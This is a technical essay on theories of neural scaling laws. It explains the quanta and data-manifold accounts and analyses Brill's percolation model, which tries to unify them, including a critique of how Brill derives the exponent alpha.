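# How Ari Brill's percolation model combines the quanta and data-manifold explanations of neural scaling laws

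## The two earlier explanations of scaling laws and where they conflict

In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), Ari Brill, a researcher at Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS), proposes a single statistical model of data meant to unify two explanations of neural scaling laws. One explanation is that networks learn many separate skills, some more useful than others. The other is that they approximate a smooth function on a low-dimensional surface more and more finely.

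A neural scaling law is an empirical rule that a network's test loss, its average error on examples outside its training data, falls as a power of the number of parameters, the number of training examples or the amount of computation. For parameters, this means the loss is proportional to their number raised to a negative power. The size of that power is called the scaling exponent, and it is the steepness of the straight line that the relation forms on a graph with logarithmic axes. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, cite measured exponents of about 0.076 for language models and about 0.5 for image classifiers. At 0.076, a model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16 percent lower, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. At 0.5, halving the loss takes four times as many.

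Language-model loss follows a power law over at least five orders of magnitude in model size, and different architectures trained on the same data tend to have similar exponents. A theory of scaling therefore has to explain both why the loss follows a power law and what determines the exponent.

### A sequence of skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) conjecture that many prediction problems decompose into a countable set of skills and pieces of knowledge. For example, a language model needs some knowledge of physics to continue a conversation between two physicists, and arithmetic to continue "2534 + 7261 =". They call these skills and pieces of knowledge quanta, after Max Planck's discrete packets of energy, and assume that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained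 network should acquire them in order of how much they reduce it, which the paper calls the quanta sequence. Finally, they assume that the k-th quantum helps on a randomly chosen example with a probability p_k proportional to k^(-(α+1)), where α is positive.

The scaling law then comes from adding up what the network has not yet learned. Suppose that every example depends on exactly one quantum, and that the loss on such an example is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. A network that has the first n quanta has an average loss of

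L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …).

The sum in the brackets is the share of examples that require a skill the network still lacks. Approximating it by the integral of k^(-(α+1)) from n to infinity gives n^(-α)/α, up to a constant, so the gap between the loss and its floor a shrinks in proportion to n^(-α). With α = 1, a network with the first 10 quanta lacks the relevant skill for about 6 percent of examples, and a network with the first 100 lacks it for about 0.6 percent. Each new quantum produces a small jump in the loss, and the smooth curve is an average over many jumps. The result does not depend closely on a and b being the same for every quantum. When Michaud and colleagues made the starting loss higher for rarer quanta, they got the same power law with a logarithmic correction that matters little for large n.

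Relating n to model size requires one more assumption, that every quantum occupies the same number of parameters. A network with P parameters then has room for a number of quanta proportional to P, so the loss falls as P^(-α).

The amount of training data also limits which quanta a network can learn, because rare quanta seldom appear in the training set. Of T training examples, about T × p_k use the k-th quantum. If a network needs at least r relevant examples to learn a quantum, it can learn quanta up to the n-th, where T × p_n = r. Solving for n gives a number proportional to (T/r)^(1/(α+1)), and substituting this into n^(-α) gives a loss proportional to T^(-α/(α+1)). The exponent for data, α/(α+1), is always smaller than the exponent for model size, α. When α is 1, for example, the exponent is 1/2 for data and 1 for model size. If a network sees each example only once, its loss should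 scale with the number of training steps in the same way as with data, provided that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it appears.

Marcus Hutter had published a closely related idea in 2021, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. He showed that if a learner must see each of many discrete features once, and the features' frequencies follow a power law, then the learner's error follows a power law in the amount of data. Michaud and colleagues also account for model size, assume that learning a quantum takes many examples instead of one, and try to find the quanta in real networks.

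To check that the mechanism can work, they built an artificial task out of 500 subtasks. Each input consists of 500 control bits, one of which is switched on, followed by 100 task bits. The active control bit determines which three task bits matter, and the network must output whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. Knowing the right three bits for one subtask doesn't help with another, so each subtask is a quantum by construction. They drew the kth most common subtask with a frequency proportional to k^(-1.4), which corresponds to α = 0.4, and trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

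The average loss fell as an approximate power law in parameters, data and training steps. As the theory describes, the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped sharply, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the theory predicts 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45, because the networks learned rare subtasks faster than they would if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. When the experimenters varied α, the model-size exponent was below α for small values and above it for large ones, and the data exponent was well above α/(α+1) when α was small. They suspect that stopping each run at its lowest test loss cut off some subtasks too early, since the number of subtasks that the networks eventually learned did grow with T about as predicted. They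 had put the power law into the data by hand, so the experiment shows what would follow if natural data had such a structure.

It is much harder to establish whether the frequencies of quanta in language follow a power law. Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, on about 10 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text. The loss of the six smallest of the seven models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, because it did not fit the line. If 0.083 is α, the frequencies of the quanta should fall as k^(-1.083).

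To look for this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss, which determines how training on that token would change the model's parameters. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that these rely on the same internal mechanism. Many groups made sense as skills. One contained cases where the model continues a numerical sequence, whatever the next number is. When ranked by size, the groups between the 100th and the 1,000th shrank with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08.

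"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" puts the uncertainty of the slope at 0.2 or more and calls the two numbers compatible. They are, but the test is weak. A slope of 1.24 ± 0.2 corresponds to an α anywhere between 0.04 and 0.44, and a language model with the higher exponent would improve with size far faster than any in the Pythia family. The method was also inaccurate on the artificial task, where it returned a slope of about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4.

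### A surface in ever finer pieces

In the other explanation, Sharma and Kaplan treat a network as approximating a function, and ask how the error shrinks as the network gains capacity. They don't need to assume that the network learns skills.

A function on a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is Lipschitz if its rate of change never exceeds some fixed limit. The crudest way to approximate such a function is to divide the cube into N = s^(-D) smaller cubes of side s and assign one constant value to each. Within a small cube, the function can differ from that value by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s². Since s = N^(-1/D), the loss falls as N^(-2/D).

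A better approximation fits a sloping plane in each small cube instead of a constant. If the function is smooth, the remaining error comes from its curvature and is proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴ and the loss to N^(-4/D). This case applies to networks built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron that leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made up of linear pieces. There can be many more pieces than parameters, but the pieces cannot all vary independently, so Sharma and Kaplan use the number of parameters as N. The exponent is the same when the network outputs probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, the usual measure for language models, because the excess loss is again quadratic in small errors. Piecewise-constant and piecewise-linear models both fit the form N^(-c/D), with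 c equal to 2 for the first and 4 for the second.

If D were the number of pixels in an image, adding parameters would barely reduce the loss. The theory is therefore plausible only if networks compress their inputs onto a surface, or manifold, of far fewer dimensions, keeping just the features that matter for the task. D is then the intrinsic dimension of that surface, the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. Halving the size of the pieces takes 2^D times as many parameters, so a large D means a small exponent. It also means a long straight line on a log-log plot, because even a modest gain in resolution requires a model many orders of magnitude larger.

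4/D is a lower limit for the exponent. The exponent should equal 4/D only for generic functions, and it can be larger when a function has some special simplicity that makes it easier to approximate.

The theory is easier to test because D can be measured independently of scaling. Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the activations in a trained network's last hidden layer. For each data point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a D-dimensional surface, the share of points for which this ratio is below μ is 1 − μ^(-D), so they could estimate D from the distribution of the ratios.

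In their cleanest tests, "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate the outputs of a randomly initialised "teacher" network, using an unlimited supply of random inputs. They varied the dimension of the problem by switching on between 2 and 19 of the teacher's inputs. Across the whole range, four divided by the measured scaling exponent was close to the measured intrinsic dimension. The agreement with the number of active inputs was looser, with a factor of about 5.5 instead of the theory's 4. They attributed part of the gap to random teachers using their inputs too simply, and when they picked the most nonlinear of 5,000 teachers, the factor fell to 4.6.

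Two further experiments tested more specific predictions of the theory. If the loss raises the error to the power p instead of squaring it, the exponent should be 2p/D, and it was. If the target is a sum of separate functions of separate inputs, a network can model each part on its own, so only the part with the highest dimension should determine the exponent. The target in this test was the sum of a function of dimension about 3 and one of dimension about 5.3. The measured dimension of the data was roughly the sum of the two, but the exponent depended only on the larger one. These results are good evidence that the theory describes something real about how networks fit smooth functions. However, random teachers are smooth by design, just as the parity task was designed to consist of discrete skills.

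Results on natural images are more mixed. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, matched the prediction quite well. Measurements by other groups with stronger networks also fit it, giving an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate and an intrinsic dimension of about 8, which equals 4/0.5. But the law is supposed to hold when data are unlimited, and even the smallest of Sharma and Kaplan's networks did better on its training images than on new ones, which makes the result harder to interpret. On three other image datasets, the power laws were less clear.

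The equality fails for language. An exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of more than 90 in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. That would correspond to an exponent below 0.045. The measurement is consistent with the lower limit, but so is any sufficiently large dimension. Their method tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so the true gap may be wider. The first attention layer gave values between 50 and 80, much closer to the prediction, but they did not count them because early layers need not reflect what the model uses to predict the next token. The activations within a single passage of 1,024 tokens had a dimension of only about 7, which is harder to reconcile with the idea of one surface. Sharma and Kaplan concluded that a single intrinsic dimension may not describe language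 data well.

### When the data set the exponent

Kaplan and Sharma, with three colleagues at Google, extended the argument from model size to dataset size in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri et al., 2021). They distinguish two kinds of scaling, each of which can occur with respect to data or model size.

In what they call the resolution-limited regime, one of the two resources is effectively infinite and the scarce one limits how finely the network can resolve the data manifold. Parameters limit resolution as in the argument above. Training examples limit it similarly, because a network that fits its training data perfectly has to interpolate between the training points, and the typical distance from a new point to the nearest training point shrinks as T^(-1/D). If the network is accurate to linear order between points, the loss again falls as T^(-4/D).

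In the variance-limited regime, by contrast, the scarce resource stays fixed and the plentiful one grows further. A small network trained on an enormous dataset already has a test loss near the best that its size permits. The remaining gap depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and it shrinks as 1/T. Likewise, as a very wide network trained on a small, fixed dataset gets wider, its behaviour approaches a limit, and the difference from that limit shrinks as one over the width. The exponent is 1 in both cases. Bahri and colleagues found values close to 1 for several architectures and datasets, using networks of about 1,000 parameters to test scaling with dataset size and training sets of about 100 examples to test scaling with width.

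An exponent that is 1 for every dataset carries no information about the data. The quanta and manifold theories conflict only over the resolution-limited regime, where the exponents are small and varied, such as the 0.076 for language. In this regime, Bahri and colleagues confirmed the 4/D rule for teacher and student networks as they varied the amount of data, but found the relation less clear for standard image datasets. They also merged the 100 classes of another image dataset into fewer, broader ones and saw no visible change in the exponent, whereas adding noise to images changed it strongly. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the shape of the inputs than on the task, as one would expect if networks use their capacity to resolve a manifold.

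### Jumps against refinement

The theories disagree about what additional capacity does. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, it adds skills without changing the existing ones, so the loss on any one example should stay flat and then drop. Sharma and Kaplan expect it to let the model divide the data manifold into smaller pieces, which should make the loss decline gradually everywhere.

In the Pythia models, the loss on some individual tokens falls abruptly at a particular model size, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the gradual curves as cases where many quanta each contribute a little, which they call "polygenic", a term from genetics. This interpretation is possible, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because the sum of enough small jumps looks like a smooth curve. It also departs from the derivation, which assigned a single quantum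 to each example. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they grant that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. The abrupt curves aren't decisive either, because some could be noise when there is only one training run at each model size.

In principle, the two theories disagree more sharply about how the exponents for model size and dataset size are related. The manifold theory gives both the same exponent, c/D, while the quanta theory gives α for model size and a smaller exponent, α/(α+1), for dataset size. Published measurements have not settled the matter. Michaud and colleagues note that most results from one large set of experiments, by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, show the smaller data exponent, but Sharma and Kaplan, citing the same experiments among others, report that data exponents are slightly larger in almost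 all cases. The difference would be hard to see in language models, because with α at 0.076, the quanta theory gives a data exponent of 0.071.

The two explanations use similar mathematics. Bahri and colleagues also analysed linear models, which learn a series of patterns in order of importance. When the importance of the i-th pattern falls as a power of i, the loss is a sum over the patterns not yet learned, much like the sum over missing quanta. Unlike the quanta explanation, Bahri and colleagues also explain where the power law comes from. A smooth function on a D-dimensional manifold forces the importance of successive patterns to fall at least as fast as a power law whose steepness depends on D.

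The quanta theory assumes a power law in the frequencies of the quanta, with α as a free parameter read off from the scaling curve, so it explains one power law by assuming another. The manifold theory derives its power law and ties the exponent to a measurable quantity, but it assumes that the data lie on a single manifold of fixed dimension and that the target is a single smooth function on it. This assumption is reasonable for a random teacher network but doubtful for a corpus that contains sonnets, Python code and chess games.

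Brill raises the first of these points against all theories that start from power-law features. These theories show that structured data can produce scaling laws, but they do not explain why the same structure should appear in such different domains. As motivation for the work, Brill cites two problems from a 2024 survey by Usman Anwar and colleagues on foundational challenges in making large language models safe. The problems are how to unify the manifold and feature-learning theories of scaling, and how the data distribution limits the scaling exponents.

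## Brill's model of data as randomly formed clusters

To explain the power law, Brill assumes that the function to be learned depends on context and that learning is general-purpose. Together, these assumptions allow Brill to treat an unknown data distribution as a random one, whose statistics physicists already know.

### Two assumptions about natural data

The target function is the ideal rule from inputs to outputs that a network tries to learn. Brill assumes that this rule behaves differently in different contexts. For example, a language model should continue a line of Shakespeare with a sonnet, a software specification with Python code, and the record of a chess game with a good move. Brill describes this with a higher-order function, which takes an input x and returns another function, f_x, suited to the context of x. Applying f_x to x then gives the correct output. As in Sharma and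 Kaplan's theory, each f_x is Lipschitz. A network therefore has to work out which function applies and approximate it.

The model treats any two inputs as either sharing a function or not, but contexts blend into one another. In *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, Brill (2024) acknowledges that this is an approximation and that links of varying strength might better describe concepts with fuzzy boundaries.

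More fundamentally, the correct outputs do not determine the functions f_x. One could choose the entire target function as f_x for every x, so that all inputs share one function. Finding the contexts in a real dataset would require a rule for deciding when two inputs need different functions, and Brill does not give one.

The second assumption is that the learning system has no built-in knowledge of its task, so the format of its inputs is unrelated to the structure of the world the data describe. For example, a sentence keeps its meaning whether it is spoken, written, signed or encoded as a list of token vectors. Because the format is arbitrary, Brill treats the way the world's structure appears in it as random.

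Brill names several exceptions. In a table of handcrafted features, someone has already chosen columns that matter for the task. In modular arithmetic and similar algorithmic tasks, the symbols correspond directly to the mathematical objects. Brill puts Michaud and colleagues' work in this group, so Brill's theory does not cover the artificial parity task they used to test the quanta theory. A language model may also rely on surface statistics, such as which words tend to follow which, without using the words' meaning. Brill expects the theory to apply to the extent that a dataset's structure comes from the world rather than from its format.

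Even where none of these exceptions applies, an arbitrary format is not necessarily random. Brill's mathematics requires the links between inputs to form independently of one another. The pixel format was not designed for recognising dogs, but if slightly brightening one pixel leaves a picture of a dog recognisable, slightly brightening the next pixel probably will too. Brill first removes known symmetries from the data, such as the fact that shifting an image does not change what it shows, but this does not make everything else independent. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, list random placement of the data among the model's limitations, along with its failure to represent how features combine into larger wholes.

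### From a lattice to clusters

Brill represents every possible input as a site on a lattice, a regular grid with d axes. Each axis is one way inputs can vary once the symmetries are removed. Sensors and number formats have limited precision, so each axis has a finite number L of distinguishable values, and the lattice has L^d sites. A lattice with 100 axes and 256 values on each has about 10^241 sites, so any real dataset samples a tiny fraction of them.

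Two sites are neighbours if they are one step apart along one axis. Brill draws a bond between neighbours x_i and x_j if their functions f_i and f_j are interchangeable, meaning that they agree at both sites. The share of neighbouring pairs with a bond is p. Sites connected by a chain of bonds form a cluster, within which a network can generalise from one input to another. A site without bonds is out of distribution, because a network could only memorise its output.

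Percolation theory describes the clusters that form when bonds are placed at random. All clusters are finite when p is below a critical threshold p_c, but above it, one cluster extends across the whole lattice.

The threshold is easy to calculate when there are many dimensions. A random path through a high-dimensional lattice almost never crosses itself, so clusters have almost no loops and can be treated as trees. In a lattice with d dimensions, each site has 2d neighbours. When we follow a bond to a new site, one of its neighbours is the site we came from. Each of the other 2d − 1 is bonded to it with probability p, so on average the cluster continues to p(2d − 1) further sites. If this number is below one, the cluster eventually stops growing, and if it is above one, the cluster may grow forever. The threshold is therefore p_c = 1/(2d − 1), or about 0.5 percent for a lattice with 100 dimensions.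 The tree approximation gives the correct exponents for any lattice with six or more dimensions, and realistic inputs have far more than six.

The first of these exponents, τ, describes how the number of clusters falls with their size. At the threshold, a cluster grows like a family in which each member has one child on average. The probability that such a family dies out after exactly s members is proportional to s^(-3/2) for large s. This is also the probability that a randomly chosen site lies in a cluster of size s. Since a cluster of size s has s chances to contain the chosen site, we divide by s to find that the number of such clusters is proportional to s^(-5/2), so τ = 5/2. Clusters of 1,000 sites are therefore roughly 300 times rarer than clusters of 100.

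The second exponent is the fractal dimension D, which describes how the number of sites in a cluster grows with its width. In a random tree of s sites, the typical path between two sites has a length proportional to √s. This path moves through the lattice like a random walk, which typically ends about √l from its starting point after l steps. The width is therefore proportional to s^(1/4), so s grows as the fourth power of the width and D = 4. Doubling a cluster's width multiplies its number of sites by 16, whether the lattice has 10 axes or 10,000.

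These clusters connect the two earlier explanations. Each finite cluster has its own function, so it is a separate subtask like one of Michaud and colleagues' quanta. Each such cluster is also a four-dimensional object on which the network must approximate a smooth function, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. A network can therefore improve by learning the functions of more clusters or by refining its approximations of those it has already learned.

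### Deriving α

To obtain a quanta sequence, Brill needs to know how much each cluster contributes to the loss and how quickly cluster size falls with rank.

In ordinary supervised learning, a cluster's contribution is proportional to its size. This is because every site in the distribution is equally likely to be a test question, and learning the function of a cluster with s sites helps to answer s of them.

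When a network predicts a missing token, the known tokens fix all the coordinates except one. The number of questions to which a cluster of width R is relevant then grows as R^(D-1), and the average gain on each question grows as R. The total gain therefore grows as R^D, which is again proportional to s. This argument only works for clusters of moderate width, because a very narrow cluster barely changes the predicted probabilities and one that spans the whole vocabulary doesn't narrow down the answer.

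Brill then derives the relation between size and rank at the threshold as follows:

1. The number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(-τ).
2. The probability that a random site lies in a cluster of size s is therefore proportional to s × s^(-τ) = s^(-(τ-1)).
3. Adding up these probabilities for all sizes from s upwards gives P(s) = s^(-(τ-2)), the share of sites in clusters of size s or more.
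4. Brill takes a cluster's rank k, counting from the largest, to be proportional to P(s). Solving for s gives a size proportional to k^(-1/(τ-2)).
5. In the quanta sequence, the k-th quantum reduces the loss in proportion to k^(-(α+1)). Setting α + 1 equal to 1/(τ − 2) gives α = (3 − τ)/(τ − 2).

With τ = 5/2, the size falls as k^(-2), so α = 1.

Brill derives the power law from random bonds and gets a specific value of α that is the same for every high-dimensional dataset. This would be a substantial advance on Michaud and colleagues' theory, which assumed the power law and left α free. In six or more dimensions, p is the only adjustable number in the description of the data.

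### What the ranking counts

The fourth step appears to be wrong. Brill cites a review of power laws by the physicist Mark Newman for the rule that rank is proportional to the cumulative distribution. That rule holds only if the ranking and the distribution are based on counts of the same things. A cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large as it is, but P(s) is a share of sites.

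Suppose a lattice has one cluster of 1,000 sites and 1,000 clusters of one site each. The large cluster contains half of the sites, so P is 0.5 for it and 1 for the small ones. The large cluster has rank 1 and the last small one has rank 1,001, so rank is not proportional to P. If it were, the last small cluster would have rank 2.

To count clusters, we add up s^(-τ) instead of s^(-(τ-1)). The number of clusters of size s or more is then proportional to s^(-(τ-1)). The size of the k-th largest cluster is therefore proportional to k^(-1/(τ-1)). For τ = 5/2, the size falls as k^(-2/3) instead of k^(-2). Since α + 1 is 2/3, α is −1/3.

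A negative α means that there is no scaling law of the kind Michaud and colleagues derived, because their sum over the unlearned quanta is finite only if α is positive. When sizes fall as slowly as k^(-2/3), most sites lie in the many small clusters. If the clusters are ranked by size, the top fraction q contains about q^(1/3) of the sites, so a network would have to learn the largest eighth of the clusters to cover half of the sites. On a lattice with 10^241 sites, learning the billion largest clusters would make almost no difference to the loss.

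Using a lattice with fewer dimensions does not make α positive. Counting clusters gives α = (2 − τ)/(τ − 1), which is negative whenever τ is greater than 2, and τ must be greater than 2 for the total in Brill's second step to be finite.

Physicists who study how atomic nuclei break into fragments have already worked out how cluster size depends on rank. In 1996, Watanabe reported that clusters in simulated percolation at the threshold follow Zipf's law, meaning the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to 1/k. Campi and Krivine, in *Zipf's law in Multifragmentation*, showed that the exponent should be 1/(τ − 1), using the same count of clusters as above. In their simulation of a small three-dimensional system, τ was about 2.16 and the measured exponent was 0.90, within 4 percent of the value their formula gives. Brill's formula, 1/(τ − 2), would give about 6.

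In *Zipf's law in Nuclear Multifragmentation and Percolation Theory*, Paech, Bauer and Pratt (2007) calculated the average size of the n-th largest cluster for values of τ between 2 and 3, a range that includes Brill's 5/2. They found that Zipf's law needs a correction for the largest few clusters and that its exponent is not generally 1. For an infinite system, it was almost exactly 1/(τ − 1).

Brill's later work uses the right distribution but does not revisit α. In an appendix, Brill and Carlson note that picking a random site gives a different size distribution from picking a random cluster. They also calculate that the number of clusters above size s falls as s^(-3/2), which implies that the kth largest cluster has size proportional to k^(-2/3). They cite the 2024 analysis of scaling laws but do not mention that this result conflicts with it.

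The clusters in Brill's 2024 simulations have sizes that fall as k^(-2), but only because Brill grew each one from a starting site. This is equivalent to picking random sites and taking the clusters that contain them, so large clusters appear more often than they would in a list of all the clusters on a lattice. Large clusters might be overrepresented in real datasets in the same way, but percolation alone gives no reason to expect it.

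The mistake invalidates Brill's use of percolation to derive a quanta sequence with a positive α, and with it the prediction that α = 1. It does not affect the values of τ and D or the description of clusters as both subtasks and low-dimensional objects. Brill's later formulas for the loss also remain useful, because they take α as an input and apply to any quanta sequence with a positive α.

### Why data might lie near the threshold

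Even if the ranking were correct, cluster sizes would follow a power law at all sizes only at the threshold, p = p_c. Away from the threshold, the number of finite clusters falls exponentially beyond a certain size. Above the threshold, most occupied sites belong to the single spanning cluster.

Brill argues that real datasets may lie near p_c because people select data from which it is feasible to learn, and learning is both useful and efficient only near this threshold. If p is far below p_c, the data look random, and a network can do little more than memorise them. If p is far above p_c, one function covers almost everything, but it depends on so many input dimensions at once that learning is extremely slow, with a scaling exponent proportional to 1/d.

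A selection effect of this sort is plausible, since researchers rarely train large models on unlearnable data, but it would have to select for p very close to p_c. In the tree approximation, the exponential decline begins at around 2/ε² sites, where ε is the relative distance between p and p_c. If cluster size fell as k^(-2) with rank k, a power law over 100,000 ranks would require sizes to span a factor of ten billion. To allow that span, p would have to be within about 0.0014 percent of p_c. Learnability seems far too loose a criterion to select such a narrow range.

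Some physical systems reach a critical point on their own, a behaviour physicists call self-organised criticality. Brill acknowledges that the model has no mechanism for this and that p is a free parameter.

*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), a blog post on the origin of scaling laws, also argues that general learning algorithms are worthwhile only near a critical balance. It describes the world as a hierarchy of ever finer distinctions and compares how much predictive information each level contains. If each level contains much less than the one above, a few coarse features explain almost everything. For example, a long series of tosses of a biased coin looks complicated, but the only thing to learn is the bias. If each level contains more than the one above, nearly all the information is in details too fine for any learner to reach, and the world looks like noise. Learning is useful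 at every scale only if each level contains about as much information as the one above, and preferably slightly less.

The same test applies to the quanta if each doubling of rank is treated as a level. The ratio is then 2^(-α). Brill's α of 1 gives a ratio of 0.5, while the 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured in the Pythia models gives 0.94, just below one. The corrected value for percolation, −1/3, gives about 1.26. This is above one, so by this measure a lattice at the percolation threshold is on the noisy side, with too much of its structure in small clusters for learning to be efficient.

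*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* also suggests a way for power laws to arise without such precise tuning. A mixture of many sources can follow a power law even if no single source does, provided that the sources cover a wide range of scales and each contributes new information. That seems a more natural description of text gathered from across the internet than a lattice almost exactly at its threshold. However, the argument is qualitative and does not predict a value for α.

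## Which regime reproduces which explanation

In a forum post about the paper, Brill describes natural datasets as consisting either of one dominant low-dimensional manifold or of discrete clusters with power-law sizes. The first case arises above the percolation threshold, where only the manifold law can hold. In the second case, at or below the threshold, either the quanta law or the manifold law can appear. Learning new clusters and refining known ones both lower the loss, and the slower of the two sets the scaling exponent.

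The outcome depends on α and on c/D, which here describes how fast the error on a single cluster falls as the network devotes more capacity to it. The formulas below hold for any positive α. The numerical examples use Brill's value of 1, which depends on the faulty ranking step, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not predictions.

### Dividing capacity among clusters

Brill measures capacity in effective degrees of freedom, N, which can be fewer than the network's parameters. Suppose that a network has unlimited data and perfect training, and divides its N units of capacity among the clusters so as to make the loss as small as possible. If the k-th largest cluster receives n_k units, and n_k is at least one, it adds

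k^(-(α+1)) × n_k^(-c/D)

to the loss. The first factor is the cluster's contribution before the network has learned anything about it. The second is Sharma and Kaplan's law, applied to this cluster alone. A cluster that receives nothing contributes its full k^(-(α+1)).

The best division of capacity follows in five steps:

1. One more unit for cluster k lowers the loss by about (c/D) × k^(-(α+1)) × n_k^(-(c/D+1)).
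2. This gain must be equal for all the clusters the network has learned. If it were not, moving a unit from a cluster with a small gain to one with a large gain would lower the loss.
3. Equal gains require n_k to be proportional to k^(b-1), where b = (c/D − α)/(c/D + 1).
4. Brill stops the allocation at the rank K where n_k has fallen to one unit, so n_k = (K/k)^(1-b).
5. The units must add up to N. With an integral in place of the sum, this gives bN = K(1 − K^(-b)), or N = K ln K when b is zero.

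If c/D is greater than α, b is positive and the allocation falls more slowly than 1/k. Most of the capacity then goes to the many smaller clusters, the number of learned clusters grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^(-α), as in the quanta theory. If c/D is less than α, the allocation falls faster than 1/k, and the few largest clusters keep a fixed share of the capacity however big the network is. The number of learned clusters grows only as N^((1+c/D)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as N^(-c/D), as in the manifold theory.

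For a network with 500 units, α = 1 and D = 4, Brill's formulas give the following results. The last column compares the loss with that of a network that has learned nothing.

| c | Clusters learned | Units for the largest cluster | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (piecewise constant) | about 58 | about 225 | 17% |
| 4 (piecewise linear, such as ReLU networks) | about 107 | about 107 | 5% |
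| Very large | about 500 | about 1 | 0.4% |

A piecewise-constant model uses almost half its capacity on a single cluster, because fitting that cluster's function well takes so many pieces. A ReLU network is on the boundary, since c/D and α are both 1. Its loss eventually falls as (ln N)²/N, so its scaling exponent approaches 1 very slowly. On a log-log plot, the slope would have a magnitude of about 0.68 at N = 500 and only 0.85 at N = 1,000,000.

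The counts in the table are rough. For c = 2, summing the allocation over clusters gives about 635 units instead of 500, because the integral underestimates the sum. Brill's cutoff is also slightly wrong. In the loss formula, the first unit a cluster receives has no effect, since 1 raised to any power is 1, so a network should never give a cluster just one unit. For c = 4, the network does best if it starts each cluster it learns with two units. It then learns about 61 clusters instead of 107, and its loss is about 5 percent lower. These corrections change the constants but not the exponents.

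A more serious simplification is the assumption that recognising an input's cluster takes no capacity. Brill describes choosing the right function for the context as half of the target function's task. The assumption matters most when c/D is large, because the network in the last row has to tell 500 contexts apart and has already used all its capacity on their functions.

### Dividing a dataset

A network can adapt its capacity to the clusters, but under random sampling a cluster's size determines how many training examples it gets. Of T examples, about αT × k^(-(α+1)) fall in the k-th cluster. With α = 1, the number of examples falls as k^(-2), while the best allocation of capacity for a ReLU network falls only as 1/k. Large clusters therefore get more examples than necessary, and many small ones get none.

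Brill counts a cluster as learnable if the expected number of examples from it is at least one, which puts the cutoff at rank (αT)^(1/(1+α)). With α = 1 and T = 500 examples, only about 22 clusters are learnable. The total loss has one term proportional to T^(-α/(1+α)) and another proportional to T^(-c/D), and the term that shrinks more slowly dominates for large datasets.

When α is 1, a ReLU network has c/D = 1, so its loss scales with data at the quanta exponent, 1/2. A piecewise-constant model has c/D = 1/2, which is on the boundary, where the loss falls as T^(-1/2) times a slowly growing logarithm. Brill infers that manifold scaling with dataset size should be common only in data above the threshold.

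Between these two boundaries, experiments on a single network could seem to confirm both older theories. With c = 3, its loss would follow the manifold law, N^(-3/4), when experimenters varied its size, and the quanta law, T^(-1/2), when they varied the amount of data.

In the combined theory, the data exponent is never larger than the exponent for effective capacity, N. This appears to conflict with Sharma and Kaplan's reading of published experiments, in which data exponents are usually slightly larger than those for model size. However, those experiments measured model size by parameter count. If effective capacity grows more slowly than the parameter count, the measured exponent for model size will be smaller than the one for N.

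The data exponent also depends on random sampling. Brill suggests that thinning out large clusters or oversampling small ones might improve on the power law. Choosing freely how many examples to take from each cluster would be the same problem as dividing a network's capacity among clusters. Solving it would raise the data exponent from 1/2 towards 1 when α = 1 and c = 4.

### Above and below the threshold

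Above p_c, the spanning cluster dominates and there is no long sequence of quanta to learn, so the loss falls as a power law in both model size and dataset size, with exponent c/D. Just above the threshold, D is about 4, which gives a ReLU network an exponent of 1. As p increases, D rises towards the full dimension d of the data space, but Brill gives no formula for the values in between. If d is 100, the exponent eventually falls to 0.04, and halving the loss takes about 33 million times as much capacity. Brill and Carlson leave this regime to future work but suggest that clusters with loops, which become possible above the threshold, might represent overlapping concepts.

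Below p_c, Brill expects roughly the same scaling laws as at p_c, because cluster sizes still follow the same power law up to a cutoff. Brill does not work out how the cutoff affects the scaling laws. Well below p_c, the cutoff would leave the largest clusters with similar sizes, and the loss would begin to follow a power law only after a network had learned those clusters.

### How the older theories fit in

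Marcus Hutter's 2021 model, in which a learner needs to see each feature only once, is a limiting case of Brill's model. If each feature is a cluster, Hutter's model corresponds to an infinite c/D, which gives his data exponent of α/(1+α).

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) combines the same ingredients differently. Maloney and colleagues generate data from hidden features whose strengths follow a power law, and study a model that combines fixed random features instead of learning its own. Its loss falls as a power of either parameters or data until the other becomes the bottleneck. Brill points out that the intrinsic dimension in this model is proportional to 1/α, so α and the dimension describe the same property. In the percolation model they are separate, and the network's c determines which of them limits progress. Maloney and colleagues also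 choose both the number of hidden features and the steepness of their power law, while percolation has only p to adjust. Brill considers this an advantage of percolation, but it disappears if α has to be measured.

| Regime | Condition | Scaling exponent | Matching theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below p_c, model size | c/D > α | α | Michaud and colleagues |
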